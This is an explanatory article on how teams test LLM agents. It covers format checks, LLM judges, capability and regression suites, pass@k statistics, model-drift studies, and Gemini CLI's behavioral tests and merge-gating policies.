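# Testing LLM agents: prompt test suites and end-to-end evaluation on real tasks

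## The two kinds of test and the vocabulary they share

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. By itself it can draft a reply to a customer who wants a refund, but it cannot issue the refund. An agent can, because a program around the model gives it tools, such as a function that issues refunds. The program executes the tool calls that the model writes and feeds the results back for the next step. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the developer Simon Willison (2025), who had earlier crowdsourced 211 definitions of the word, settled on the definition that an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The goal determines when the loop stops.

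The program around the model is the harness. It builds the prompts, offers the tools, runs the loop and handles errors. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) puts the relation as an equation, "Agent = Model + Harness". A change to either part can break the agent, so a test of an agent is always a test of both together. That is also the position of Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a general guide to the subject that the AI company published in January 2026 and the source of much of the vocabulary below. ("Eval", short for evaluation, is the trade's word for a test of an AI system.)

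Teams test agents in two main ways. A prompt test suite is a fixed, hand-picked set of inputs with automatic checks on format, content or a single behavior, and it is quick enough to run many times a day. An end-to-end evaluation runs the complete agent on a whole task in a realistic environment and mainly grades the result. It takes longer and costs more. A behavioral test falls between the two. It is a short agent run that checks whether the agent took one observable action, such as calling a given tool.

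Many teams run such tests in continuous integration (CI), the practice of merging everyone's changes into a shared codebase often, at least daily by the usual standard, and automatically building and testing the code each time. GitHub's *Continuous integration* describes a server that runs the tests when someone pushes code, or on a schedule, and shows the results in the pull request, the page where a proposed change waits for review. A test result that can stop a merge is a gate. Gates have to be quick, so *Continuous Integration* (2024) recommends about ten minutes for the first round of tests and leaves the slower end-to-end ones, which might take a couple of hours, to a second stage. It also says that "99.9% green is still red", a standard that suits ordinary code better than a model whose output varies from run to run.

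### One edit, three checks

Suppose a shop runs a refund agent similar to one that Anthropic sketches in its guide. The agent has tools to verify a customer's identity, look up the refund policy, process a refund and send a confirmation. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness puts before every conversation, has grown to two pages, and a developer cuts it to one. The cut removes the instruction to refund sale items at the price paid, not the list price. Three checks run on the pull request.

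| Check | What runs | Condition for a pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | One model call on a fixed customer message | The reply is valid JSON (a structured data format) with an order number, an amount and a reason | Pass |
| Tool choice | The agent up to its first tool call, for a customer who has not yet proved who they are | The call goes to the identity tool | Pass |
| Whole task | A full conversation, with a second model playing the customer and a test database behind the tools | The database holds one refund of $56 and the ticket is closed | Fail: the refund is $80 |

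The format check and the tool-choice check finish in seconds, and a failure in either would be easy to trace to its cause. But neither check uses the correct price, so neither can detect the overpayment.

A different edit reverses the result. Suppose the developer adds a line asking for a warmer tone, and the model starts putting a friendly sentence before its JSON. The format check fails, but the whole-task check may well pass, because the harness retries after a malformed reply and the refund goes through on the second attempt. The retry adds a short delay and an extra model call.

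Anthropic's course page *Continuous evals in CI* describes a similar invented case with a coding agent at an insurer. Someone trims the agent's instruction file and deletes a line that forbids logging whole responses. The line looks redundant because other safeguards already keep fields tagged as personal data out of the logs. The CI suite then has the agent add debug logging to a program. Four of five checks pass, including the insurer's own privacy script. The fifth finds a customer's name and phone number in the log, because they were in a free-text field that nobody had tagged.

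### Three choices inside one contrast

A team can make three choices separately when testing an agent: how much of the system to run, where the cases come from, and what the grader checks. The distinction between fast prompt tests and slow real-task tests combines all three.

LangChain's *Evaluating Deep Agents* (2025) classifies tests by how much of the agent's work they run: a single step (only the agent's next action), a full turn (everything the agent does with one input) or multiple turns (a conversation). LangChain makes tools for building agents, and about half the test cases for its own four applications were single steps, on the grounds that regressions (losses of something the agent could do before a change) often occur at individual decision points. A single-step test can start partway through a conversation, for example by supplying the first nine messages and examining only the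 tenth.

Cases can come from a developer's imagination, from past failures or from real work. In *How we build evals for Deep Agents*, Trivedy, Daugherty and colleagues (2026) describe a later LangChain suite that mixes mistakes from the company's daily use of its agents, tasks adapted from public benchmarks, and tests written by hand. They group the tests by what they test rather than by origin, which seems right, because origin does very little to determine how much of the agent a test runs. A real incident in which the refund agent skipped the identity check can become a test of one model call. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) wrote the customer-service tasks in *τ-bench* by hand, yet each runs a full conversation against a working database.

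Tests can grade format, steps or outcome, and one run can be used to grade several of these. In LangChain's example, a user tells a calendar agent never to schedule meetings before 9 a.m. One check looks for a call that edits the agent's memory file, another for a final message confirming the change, and a third for the rule itself in the file. An agent that edits the file but writes the wrong hour can pass the first two. *Testing Agent Skills Systematically with Evals* (Kundel and Chua, 2026), a guide for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, adds efficiency, which means checking for needless commands and excess tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill). The guide's suite also shows that the three choices are only loosely linked, since it consists of 10 to 20 hand-picked prompts, like a prompt test suite, but each prompt starts a complete agent run.

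Real tasks are also selected before they are used as tests. *SWE-bench* (2023), a benchmark in which agents repair reported bugs in open-source software, started from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 Python projects and kept 2,294, or 2.5%. Each one had to resolve a reported issue and come with at least one test that failed before the repair and passed after it. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) started from 29.5 million pull requests. Requiring tests removed a large fraction, and also requiring a linked issue cut the pool by nearly a factor of ten. *TerminalWorld* (2026) has 1,530 tasks taken from real command-line work and selected 200 of them for human verification, with a preference for long command sequences and specialized tools.

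These filters are hard to avoid, since a task without a test has no automatic grader. But they leave mostly work that somebody documented and that a test can check. The pass rate on those tasks is therefore not an estimate of the pass rate on everything a programmer does, and the term "real tasks" covers a narrower range of work than it seems to.

### Tasks, trials and graders

A task is one test, with defined inputs and success criteria. A trial is one attempt at a task. The transcript is the full record of a trial, including every message, tool call and result, and the outcome is the state of the environment afterwards. For example, if the refund agent finishes with "your money is on its way", that message is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether the refunds table has a new row.

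Scores come from outcomes more often than from transcripts, but people who read only the scores can draw badly wrong conclusions. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how Marius Buleandra, an Anthropic engineer, saw a new model beat its predecessor by nine points on data-analysis tasks. The transcripts showed that the new model habitually limited how many rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a bug in the harness. Much of the gain disappeared once the harness was fixed. Bugs can also lower scores. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reads transcripts partly because a fault in the test can stop an agent from solving a task it is able to solve.

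A grader is whatever scores a trial, and Anthropic sorts graders into code, models and people.

A code-based grader can compare strings, run unit tests, query the database or search the transcript for a tool call. It is cheap, fast and easy to debug, and it returns the same verdict every time, but it is brittle. For example, one benchmark's grader expected 96.124991… and marked 96.12 as wrong.

An LLM judge is a model used as a grader. Given a rubric, it can assess whether the refund agent explained its decision clearly, which a string comparison can't do. It costs more than grading with code, its verdicts can vary, and people have to calibrate it against human grades.

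People set the standard for the other two, and they are slow and expensive.

Code-based graders and LLM judges tend to err in opposite directions. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared both with expert annotators on web-browsing tasks and found that rule-based graders consistently underestimated agents' success, while an LLM judge overestimated it for nearly every agent. The choice of grader could also reverse a ranking. Rule-based grading ranked the model Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o on two benchmarks, but the experts preferred GPT-4o on every benchmark tested.

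Judges have improved since. In *ClawTrack* (2026), a judge's agreement with human experts reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.851, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts' agreement with one another was 0.874. This comparison slightly favors the judge, because its score measures agreement with the humans' average, which is steadier than any one person's grades. A judge's accuracy also depends on how it is set up. When *iOSWorld* (2026) graded 128 runs of a phone agent, a judge that assessed each run as a whole wrongly passed 79 rubric items, compared with 188 for a judge that went step by step.

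Human graders also make errors. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students watched recordings of phone agents and marked each run a success or a failure. Any two of them agreed 88.4% of the time on average before they resolved their disagreements through discussion.

Anthropic advises using code wherever it can do the job, judges where it cannot, and people sparingly, to check the judges. A judge should be able to answer "Unknown", and it works better when it grades one quality at a time. For the refund agent, a database query would check the amount, a judge would grade the clarity of the explanation, and a person would read a sample of both.

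### Capability suites and regression suites

A team can collect tasks for two purposes, and the same score means different things in each. A capability suite contains tasks that the agent mostly fails, so its pass rate starts low and developers try to raise it. A regression suite contains tasks that the agent already handles. Its pass rate should stay near 100%, so any drop is a warning.

Tasks move from the capability suite to the regression suite as the agent improves, which Anthropic calls graduation. Say the refund agent succeeds in only three out of ten trials when a customer paid partly by gift card. The task goes into the capability suite. The developers rewrite a tool description and later switch to a stronger model, and after some weeks the agent succeeds every time. The task can no longer show improvement, but customers have come to rely on the behavior, so the team moves it to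 the regression suite and runs it on every change.

Keeping the suites separate prevents gains on new tasks from hiding regressions on old ones. For example, an agent that passes 100% of 50 old tasks and 20% of 50 new ones averages 60%. If a change lowers the old tasks' pass rate to 90% and raises the new tasks' to 30%, the average is still 60%, even though five old tasks now fail.

Capability suites become less useful as agents improve, because a suite that an agent passes completely can show when the agent gets worse but not when it gets better. Anthropic reports that models went from 40% to over 80% within a year on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection from SWE-bench. If a strong model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task is more likely to be broken than hard. Anthropic therefore recommends writing a reference solution for each task, a known answer that passes all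 its graders, to show that the task can be solved.

### Repeated trials: pass@k and pass^k

Because a model's output varies, one trial says little about how often an agent succeeds. Let p be the success rate on a task. If the trials are independent, then over k of them

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If an agent succeeds on each independent trial with probability p, then pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do, p^k. With p = 0.75 and k = 3, pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%. The 98% is the relevant figure for a coding tool that can try three patches and keep whichever passes the tests, while the 42% is the relevant one for a refund agent, which has to get it right for each customer.

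In practice p is unknown, and putting a measured rate into the formulas gives biased answers. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) warned of this for pass@k in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. With four trials of a task whose true rate is 0.75, cubing the measured rate gives 0.52 on average, while the correct value is 0.42. The remedy is to run n trials, count the c successes, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k trials that would have met the condition. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, the estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). Yao and colleagues, who introduced pass^k, estimate it as C(c, k)/C(n, k).

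Both formulas apply to one task at a time, and the results are then averaged over tasks. Averaging the success rates first can give a very different result. In τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded in about 61% of trials. If every task had that rate, pass^8 would be 0.61⁸, or 2%. The measured figure was about 25%, because the agent succeeded at some tasks almost every time and at others rarely.

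Trials can also fail to be independent, because files left over from one can help or hinder the next. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic found that its model Claude had gained an advantage from the version history of earlier trials. Each trial should therefore start from a clean environment.

### The first 20 to 50 tasks

Anthropic's guide recommends starting end-to-end evaluation with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, though teams often delay because they think they need hundreds. The guide's reasoning is that changes to an agent early in development tend to have large effects, which are visible even in small samples. Smaller effects need more tasks or more trials, since with 20 tasks and one trial each, a single changed result moves the score by five percentage points. Tests are also easier to write early, when product requirements translate directly into test cases.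 If the team waits, it has to work out from a live system what success was supposed to mean.

The argument for drawing tasks from failures is that they reflect how people use the product. Anthropic suggests looking first at the checks developers already do by hand before a release, then at the bug tracker and support queue, and prioritizing whatever hurts users most. When a complaint is turned into a task, two experts should reach the same verdict on any given result, and the instructions should make clear everything the grader checks. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, found that a good agent can fail if a task asks for a script without saying where to save it and the tests check only one location.

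A suite made only of complaints misses the failures that nobody noticed, and Arize points to the much larger number of transcripts that nobody has read. The complaints may also all be about the same kind of mistake. If every task comes from a refund that the agent wrongly refused, an agent can get a perfect score by refunding everybody. Anthropic had this problem with web search and needed both tasks that require a search and tasks that the model should answer from what it already knows. Kundel and Chua include at least one prompt that should not trigger the behavior under test.

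There is less agreement on how far to grow the suite from there. On Anthropic's course page, every production incident becomes a permanent test, written by the team that owned the incident. Trivedy and colleagues are more cautious about accumulating tests. They argue that developers will adjust the agent until each test passes, so every test a team keeps will continue to shape the agent, even if it no longer matches anything users do.

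## Format checks and prompt regressions in single model calls

The smallest useful test of an agent is one model call with a fixed input. Such a test needs no tools or test database, so a team can run dozens in the time one full conversation takes. OpenAI's *Evals API Use-case* (2025) works through an example of testing whether a new prompt is worse than the old one. The application makes a single call to gpt-4o-mini to condense several phone notifications into one. It isn't an agent, but agents are built from calls like this.

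### Ten bundles of notifications

The test data are ten bundles of three notifications each. One bundle contains an alert about an unauthorized login, a comment on a blog post and a dinner recipe. There are no reference summaries, so an LLM judge, o3-mini, receives each bundle with its summary and labels the summary "correct" or "incorrect". Its only criterion is that a good summary is "concise and snappy".

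The script first runs the original prompt, which asks for the final summary and nothing else, on all ten bundles. It then simulates a developer's mistake by replacing that request with an instruction to make the summary longer than necessary, while keeping the same bundles and judge. With one run per prompt version, the test takes 20 summaries and 20 verdicts, and the developer compares the share of "correct" verdicts for each prompt. OpenAI reports only that the second score is "much lower", without giving figures.

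That drop was almost guaranteed because the simulated mistake damages the quality that the judge grades. Most real edits do less obvious harm, and ten bundles are very few for detecting it, so comparing verdicts bundle by bundle is better than comparing totals. If the two prompts are equally good, a bundle whose verdict changes is as likely to improve as to get worse. The chance that five changed bundles all get worse is then 1 in 32, so that result is fair evidence against the new prompt. A single change for the worse is no evidence, since it has a 1 in 2 chance of happening when only one bundle changes. Running the old prompt twice shows how many verdicts change without any edit.

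The criterion also doesn't require the output to mention the unauthorized login, so a judge that applied it literally could pass "Pasta Primavera tonight!", which is concise and snappy. A developer who cares about the login needs a separate check for it.

A comparison like this works only if the two runs differ in one thing. OpenAI's script ends with a third run that demonstrates another programming interface but also switches the model to gpt-4o. If the script is run from top to bottom, the third run also uses the worse prompt, because an earlier step has overwritten the variable that held the original. If the third score differed from the first, nobody could tell which of the three changes was responsible.

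### The checks a suite can hold

Most other checks on a single call are cheaper to run than a judge. The samples below use the refund agent from the previous section. A customer writes that the jacket in order 4417 arrived torn, and the model must reply with a JSON object containing the refund data and a short message to the customer.

| Check | Sample rule | A reply that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | The whole reply parses | `Happy to help! {"order_id": "4417", …}` |
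| Schema match | `amount` is a number | `"amount": "fifty-six dollars"` |
| Required fields | `order_id`, `amount`, `reason` and `message` are all present | An object with no `reason` |
| Exact match | `reason` is `damaged` | `"reason": "late"` |
| Pattern match | `order_id` consists of four digits | `"order_id": "#4417"` |
| Length limit | `message` has at most 300 characters | A 900-character apology |
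| Required refusal | Asked about the dose of a medicine, the model declines to advise | "Two tablets should be fine." |
| LLM judge | `message` explains why the refund is $56 and not the list price of $80 | "Your refund is on its way." |

Exact match is the easiest of these checks to get wrong. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) scored models on extracting data from text and at first marked "TechCorp Inc" wrong because the expected answer ended with a period. Ten of the 23 apparent errors were like this, and ignoring case, spaces and punctuation removed them. This works better for names than for amounts, because 56.00 becomes 5600 without its period, so a refund suite should compare amounts as numbers.

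Required refusals matter most where an answer could do harm even if it is correct. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) gives the example of an assistant in a clinical research platform that should answer questions about the software but not about diagnosis or treatment. A model can decline in many ways, so searching for the word "sorry" is a poor test of refusal. A judge handles the variation better, and code can check that forbidden content, such as a dose, is absent. As with the refund tasks, the suite also needs the opposite case, here ordinary questions that the assistant must answer.

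### What constrained output guarantees

Checks for valid JSON, schema match and required fields matter less than they used to, because providers can now force a reply to follow a schema. With constrained output, the provider turns the schema into a grammar and, each time the model chooses a token, rules out those the grammar does not allow. After `"amount":`, for example, the grammar allows only the start of a number, so the model cannot write "fifty-six dollars". It also cannot write a sentence before the opening brace.

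Willison, in *OpenAI structured outputs*, says that OpenAI's earlier JSON modes usually worked, but without a guarantee. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, a model version from August 2024 followed complex schemas 100% of the time with Structured Outputs, while a GPT-4 version from June 2023 scored under 40%. OpenAI had also trained the newer model to understand such schemas, so constraining the output explains only part of the difference.

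Constrained output guarantees only the form of the reply. In the notification example, it ensures that the judge's label is always either "correct" or "incorrect", but the judge can still pick the wrong one. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured accuracy with and without a schema, using a benchmark that compares a model's tool calls with the expected function and arguments. The Llama and Mistral models tested already wrote valid calls every time, and adding the schema changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points. Behavioral tests have to check whether a valid call goes to the right tool.

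A schema can introduce errors. If it requires an order number and the customer gave none, the model still has to fill the field. The schema should therefore allow an empty value, and the suite should include a message with no order number. *ExtractBench* (2026) found that the constrained modes of three providers each supported only part of the JSON Schema standard. On large, deeply nested schemas, constrained mode could do worse than putting the schema in the prompt, even at producing valid JSON. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which strict formats weakened models' reasoning, so a team that turns on constrained mode should rerun its content checks.

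The test suite should keep at least one format check, to confirm that the harness sends the schema and that the provider accepts it. The program also has to handle replies outside the schema, because OpenAI still lets the model refuse an unsafe request.

### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

The best-known case of a format change that broke programs predates this feature. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. For the coding task, they used the 50 latest easy problems from LeetCode, a programming exercise site. They asked the models for "the code only" and sent each reply unedited to the site's automatic judge, which runs the program against tests. GPT-4's acceptance rate fell from 52% in March to 10% in June.

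The June version had started to put code fences around its programs. These are lines of three backquotes, before and after the code, that tell a chat window how to display it. Python cannot run those lines. Chen, Zaharia and Zou also submitted the programs with all non-code text removed.

| Model version | Accepted as sent | Accepted after removing non-code text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
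| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

In June, then, GPT-4 wrote 35 correct programs, and 30 of them failed only because of the text around them.

The paper's first version lacked this comparison, and many readers took it as proof that GPT-4 had gotten worse. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023) replied that a model's capability is different from its behavior. Capability comes mostly from the expensive initial training, which companies do not repeat, but they regularly change behavior through cheaper fine-tuning. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the newer model had lost points for behavior meant to be more helpful, and that the paper did not show any loss of capability.

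Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar objection to a test of whether numbers are prime, in which the correct answer was always yes. When they added 500 composite numbers, they found that GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. Chen, Zaharia and Zou also included composites in the expanded version of their paper, but still reported a fall in accuracy from 84% to 51%. The choice of numbers probably explains the disagreement. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, most of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, while Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and excluded any with a factor below 30. A test suite that includes both answers can therefore still mislead if the cases for one of them are easy.

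Both sides were partly right about the code results. A program that passed GPT-4's replies straight to Python had failed about half the time in March and failed nine times in ten in June, which would have affected its users even though the model could still code. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that deployed code "might simply break" when the model's behavior changes. But a team that treated the 10% as a measure of coding ability might have rejected the better model over a formatting problem that a few lines of code can fix. The rise to 70% is weaker evidence than the fall to 10%, since it represents only nine more problems out of 50. A suite can test both format and coding ability by recording two results for each reply, one as sent and one after cleaning. If only the first falls, the developer should check the parser and the format instruction before concluding that the model has become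 worse at coding.

Format problems can also exaggerate the improvement from a model update. In another of the paper's tests, an agent built with LangChain searched Wikipedia to answer questions, and its exact-match score with GPT-4 rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In at least one case, the March version found the right answer but didn't give it in the format the harness expected, so the agent returned an error message. Chen, Zaharia and Zou consider this one reason for the change in score, but they don't say how much of the gain it explains.

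Models still change this way. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name in OpenAI's API. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

### Regression tests when the model changes

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) found in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* that a test that starts failing after a model update does not reliably mean that somebody broke something, whereas in ordinary software it usually does. They had five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family classify internet comments and GitHub discussions as toxic or non-toxic, using four different prompts, and counted each pair of an older and a newer model as an update. Ten updates, four prompts and two datasets gave 80 comparisons, and accuracy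 fell in 47 of them (58.8%).

The same model update could lower accuracy with one prompt and raise it with another. Between the March and June 2023 versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, accuracy on the internet comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with a plain instruction, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with the same instruction plus two examples. Developers who called the model by its general name got this update without notice. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend recording the prompt and model versions together, since a score applies only to that combination.

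Individual answers changed even more often than the totals suggest. Across all updates, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong. If answers changed independently at that rate, a ten-item suite would show a new failure in about two out of three updates. Even updates that improved overall accuracy almost always lost at least one correct answer. Most regressions were not borderline cases, since in 63.8% of them the model had given the same answer in all 20 repeated runs.

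Investigating each of these failures would take nearly all of a team's time, but overall accuracy leaves out too much. Of the 1,000 internet comments, only 41 were toxic, so a program that always answered "non-toxic" would score 95.9%, higher than any combination of model and prompt in the study. On the GitHub data, 90% of the regressions were on toxic discussions, which made up 42.5% of the set. Ma and colleagues propose testing by slices, which are groups of similar cases, such as toxic comments about code. A test would fail when a slice's score changed by more than a set threshold. For the notification suite, security alerts could be one slice and advertisements another. *CASPER* (2026) builds on this idea with a way to choose which slices to test first after a change.

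The threshold has to allow for ordinary variation. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou ran each of two versions of GPT-3.5 twice on a set of opinion questions, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's differed between runs, even with the randomness setting near its minimum. Format checks can be stricter because a reply should parse every time, so even one failure is worth investigating.

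Testers can delay a model change by pinning the model, which means requesting a dated version that the provider does not alter. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends pinning where possible and running the suite after any model update, however minor. A pinned model must still be replaced when the provider retires it, and four of the five models that Ma and colleagues tested already had retirement dates in 2024.

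### How few tests target prompts

Despite these risks, prompt tests seem to be rare, at least in open-source projects. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications built with them, and found that only around 1% of test functions target prompts. Tests of tools and similar components made up about 30% of test functions in frameworks and 39% in applications, while tests of the model itself made up about 5% in each.

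The researchers extracted almost 127,000 test functions from the projects' Python code. They randomly sampled 377 from the frameworks and 382 from the applications, then sorted them by hand by the main thing each one tests. One percent of such a sample is about four functions, so for either group alone, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to nearly 3%. The sorting also took judgment, and in a trial portion two raters agreed only moderately on what each function tested (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52). A third rater settled the differences before a single rater labeled the rest.

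The method probably undercounts prompt tests. Hasan and colleagues searched only Python files whose names begin with "test_", so they would have missed suites kept in configuration files, notebooks or online services. OpenAI's notification script would have counted only if somebody had rewritten it as a test function, and then only as one test, however many bundles it covered. They gave each function only one label, so a workflow test that also exercises a prompt counts only toward workflows. The 1% is a share of unit tests, so it doesn't show how many projects test their prompts.

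A count by project gives a different impression. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 popular open-source agent projects and found conventional tests in 87.3% of them and some form of evaluation, benchmark or adversarial testing in 49.7%. The latter category is much broader than prompt tests, and a project qualifies with a single benchmark script. Only eight projects (5.1%) had tests for adversarial prompts, such as instructions hidden in a web page that the agent reads.

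## Gemini CLI and tests of single agent behaviors

Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent for the command line, has a folder of tests for how its agent behaves. Hasan and colleagues' search of Python files would have missed them, because they are in TypeScript. Each test gives the agent a prompt and usually a few files, lets it run briefly with its normal tools, and checks which tools it called. Gemini CLI's *Behavioral Evaluations & EDK Guide* contains the rules for writing them. (EDK stands for Eval Development Kit, a set of scripts for checking the tests and reporting their results.)

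Ordinary tests can miss changes in an agent's behavior. *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (Donheiser, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent update that passes every unit test but, in production, searches the web whenever a user types "Hello". Unit tests replace the model with a stand-in, so they exercise only the code around it. Gemini CLI also has integration tests, which run the finished program on every pull request, but according to the project's *Integration tests*, some of these replay model responses saved earlier. These responses stay the same when the prompt changes, so if a developer rewrites the system prompt and the agent starts searching on every greeting, a test that replays them will still pass. The project therefore uses behavioral tests for changes to prompts and tools and ordinary integration tests for other changes, a rule set out in Gemini CLI's *Gemini-cli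 behavioral-evals*, a file of instructions for coding agents that work on the project.

### A weather question, line by line

*The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), by two Google engineers who worked on Gemini CLI's tests, gives a short example of a behavioral test. The example uses the toolkit for Antigravity, the agent platform to which Google moved Gemini CLI's individual users in June 2026 (Google, *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI*, 2026). The code is in Python, but the idea is the same.

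| Code | What it does |
|---|---|
| `@pytest.mark.asyncio` | Lets pytest, a common Python test runner, wait for the agent's replies |
| `test_agent_uses_web_search_for_live_weather` | Names the behavior, so that a failure report identifies it |
| `config = LocalAgentConfig()` | Uses the default settings |
| `async with Agent(config) as agent:` | Starts the agent and shuts it down afterwards |
| `agent.chat("What's the weather like in Mountain View, California?")` | Sends the prompt |
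| `[call.name async for call in response.tool_calls]` | Lists the tools that the agent called |
| `assert types.BuiltinTools.SEARCH_WEB in tools` | Fails the test unless web search is on that list |

If the test fails, it prints a message that the agent answered from memory.

The weather test doesn't check the agent's answer, so an agent that searches, misreads the page and reports the wrong weather will pass. An agent that searches on every message, even a greeting, will also pass. The test therefore needs a second one alongside it, in which the user says hello and the agent should not search. Anthropic added similar cases, where the agent should not search, to its own web-search tests.

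A test in Gemini CLI's own format can also supply files for the agent to work on, and must have a policy that determines whether a failure can block a merge. The guide tells contributors not to check the agent's final text, since the wording varies from run to run. Tool calls also show details that the final text may omit, such as whether the agent read several files in one call or one at a time, and whether it ran a raw shell command when a safer tool was available.

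A text check can still work if the agent could only produce the text by doing the task. The Chromium browser project has a sample test that asks an agent about a change waiting to be committed and checks the reply for the phrase "dummy content". The agent should have to read the change to find that phrase, though it could conceivably guess it because the file is called dummy.txt.

Until March 2026, all 11 of Gemini CLI's tests of the tool for remembering facts about the user restricted which tools the agent could use, in some cases to the memory tool alone. An agent with only one tool can fail by doing nothing, but it can't pick the wrong tool. The pull request *fix(evals): remove tool restrictions and add compile-time guards* (SandyTao520, 2026) removed these restrictions and similar ones in six other tests, and made any new test that restricts the tools fail to compile. The three affected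 test files were then run three times on each of six models, and all 54 runs passed. The restrictions had made the tests less realistic, but they don't seem to have been hiding failures.

### Which tests can block a merge

Each test has one of three policies. An `ALWAYS_PASSES` test runs in CI, where a failure can block a merge. A `USUALLY_PASSES` test runs nightly and cannot block anything, but the team can track its pass rate for each model. The guide also allows `USUALLY_FAILS` without defining it. The name suggests a test for a behavior that the agent mostly lacks so far, like a task in a capability suite.

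New tests should start as `USUALLY_PASSES`. A test's author runs it at least three times before submitting it, and the team promotes it once its nightly results have been stable. Three runs will catch only very unreliable tests, since a test that fails one time in ten passes all three runs 73% of the time. In a month of nightly runs, the same test would fail about three times on average. Promotion resembles Anthropic's graduation of tests from a capability suite to a regression suite, except that Gemini CLI's developers also demote tests.

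A separate program, the validator, examines the test files without running the agent, so it costs no model calls and gives the same result every time. It has nine rules, and breaking any of eight of them blocks CI. Each test needs:

- a correctly named file, a valid policy and a fixed name
- a suite name and type
- a prompt that isn't empty
- files to work on, if the behavior involves reading or editing files
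- a check on at least one tool call
- references only to tools that exist

The rule about existing tools keeps tests from becoming useless without anyone noticing. If someone renames a tool, a test checking that the agent never calls the old name will always pass.

The ninth rule is that new tests should not start as `ALWAYS_PASSES`, but breaking it produces only a warning. A contributor can therefore add an untried test that blocks merges, and a reviewer has to notice it.

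### The gate in early 2026

On February 9, 2026, Mullen demoted a test of how the agent handles errors that were in the code before it started work. NTaylorMullen (2026), in *chore(evals): update validation_fidelity_pre_existing_errors to USUALLY_PASSES*, explains that the agent's behavior in this test varied between runs and that the new policy would reduce noise in CI. Two days later, jerop (2026) demoted all the memory tests in *test(evals): mark all save_memory evals as USUALLY_PASSES due to unreliability*. This pull request was linked as a blocker to a new workflow for planning tasks, which had no obvious connection with memory.

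On February 18, a test of how the agent handles contradictory instructions kept timing out because the model was overloaded, and the failures were holding up critical merges. In *Disable failing eval test*, chrstnb (2026) proposed switching the test off. A reviewer asked to demote it to `USUALLY_PASSES` instead, which would also have unblocked the merges but kept the test in the nightly results. The pull request was merged about half an hour after it was opened.

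On the morning of March 2, the tests blocked CI again. Gunderman removed the block, investigated, and this time found a regression in Gemini CLI itself. According to the release notes, the fix increased the default headers timeout to five minutes. This timeout is how long the program waits for a server to begin its reply, so the fault was in the harness's network settings, not in a prompt or tool. The fault may well have looked like the overload two weeks earlier. A team that had learned to dismiss timeouts as noise could have muted the tests and left it in place.

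Gunderman then restored the gate in a narrower form. *ci(evals): only run evals in CI if prompts or tools changed* (gundermanc, 2026) describes a script that runs the tests only if a pull request changes files in the folders for prompts or tools. Gunderman added the test folder to that list at a reviewer's suggestion. The gate runs only the `ALWAYS_PASSES` tests, so a pull request can still break a `USUALLY_PASSES` test without anyone noticing before the merge.

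The filter spares most contributors from unrelated failures, but it could let through a fault like the one Gunderman had just fixed. Another of Gunderman's pull requests from that day, *Add some dos and don'ts to behavioral evals README* (gundermanc, 2026), set a network timeout in a file outside all three folders. A later change to that file alone would not trigger the gate. The provider's updates to the model don't involve a pull request. The project depends on its nightly runs to test both kinds of change.

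In April the developers added a manual approval step to a separate workflow that tests pull requests. When a pull request changes how the agent is steered, for example by editing a prompt, the workflow posts a comment, and the tests wait until a maintainer approves them. *Alisa/approve button* (alisa-alisa, 2026) explains that the runs are expensive. It also explains that tests of an outsider's code need the project's API key, so somebody should look at the code before it gets access to that key.

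### What a failing test explains

Mullen and Gunderman argue for behavioral tests mainly because they help developers diagnose failures. Developers of coding agents often run an end-to-end benchmark such as Terminal-Bench and see the score move by a few percentage points without knowing why. The agent may have guessed when a request was ambiguous, skipped the tests before submitting its work, or invented a command-line option, and a single score does not distinguish between these. A behavioral test checks one behavior, such as whether the agent runs the local validator after editing a build file, so a failure at least identifies what the agent did not do.

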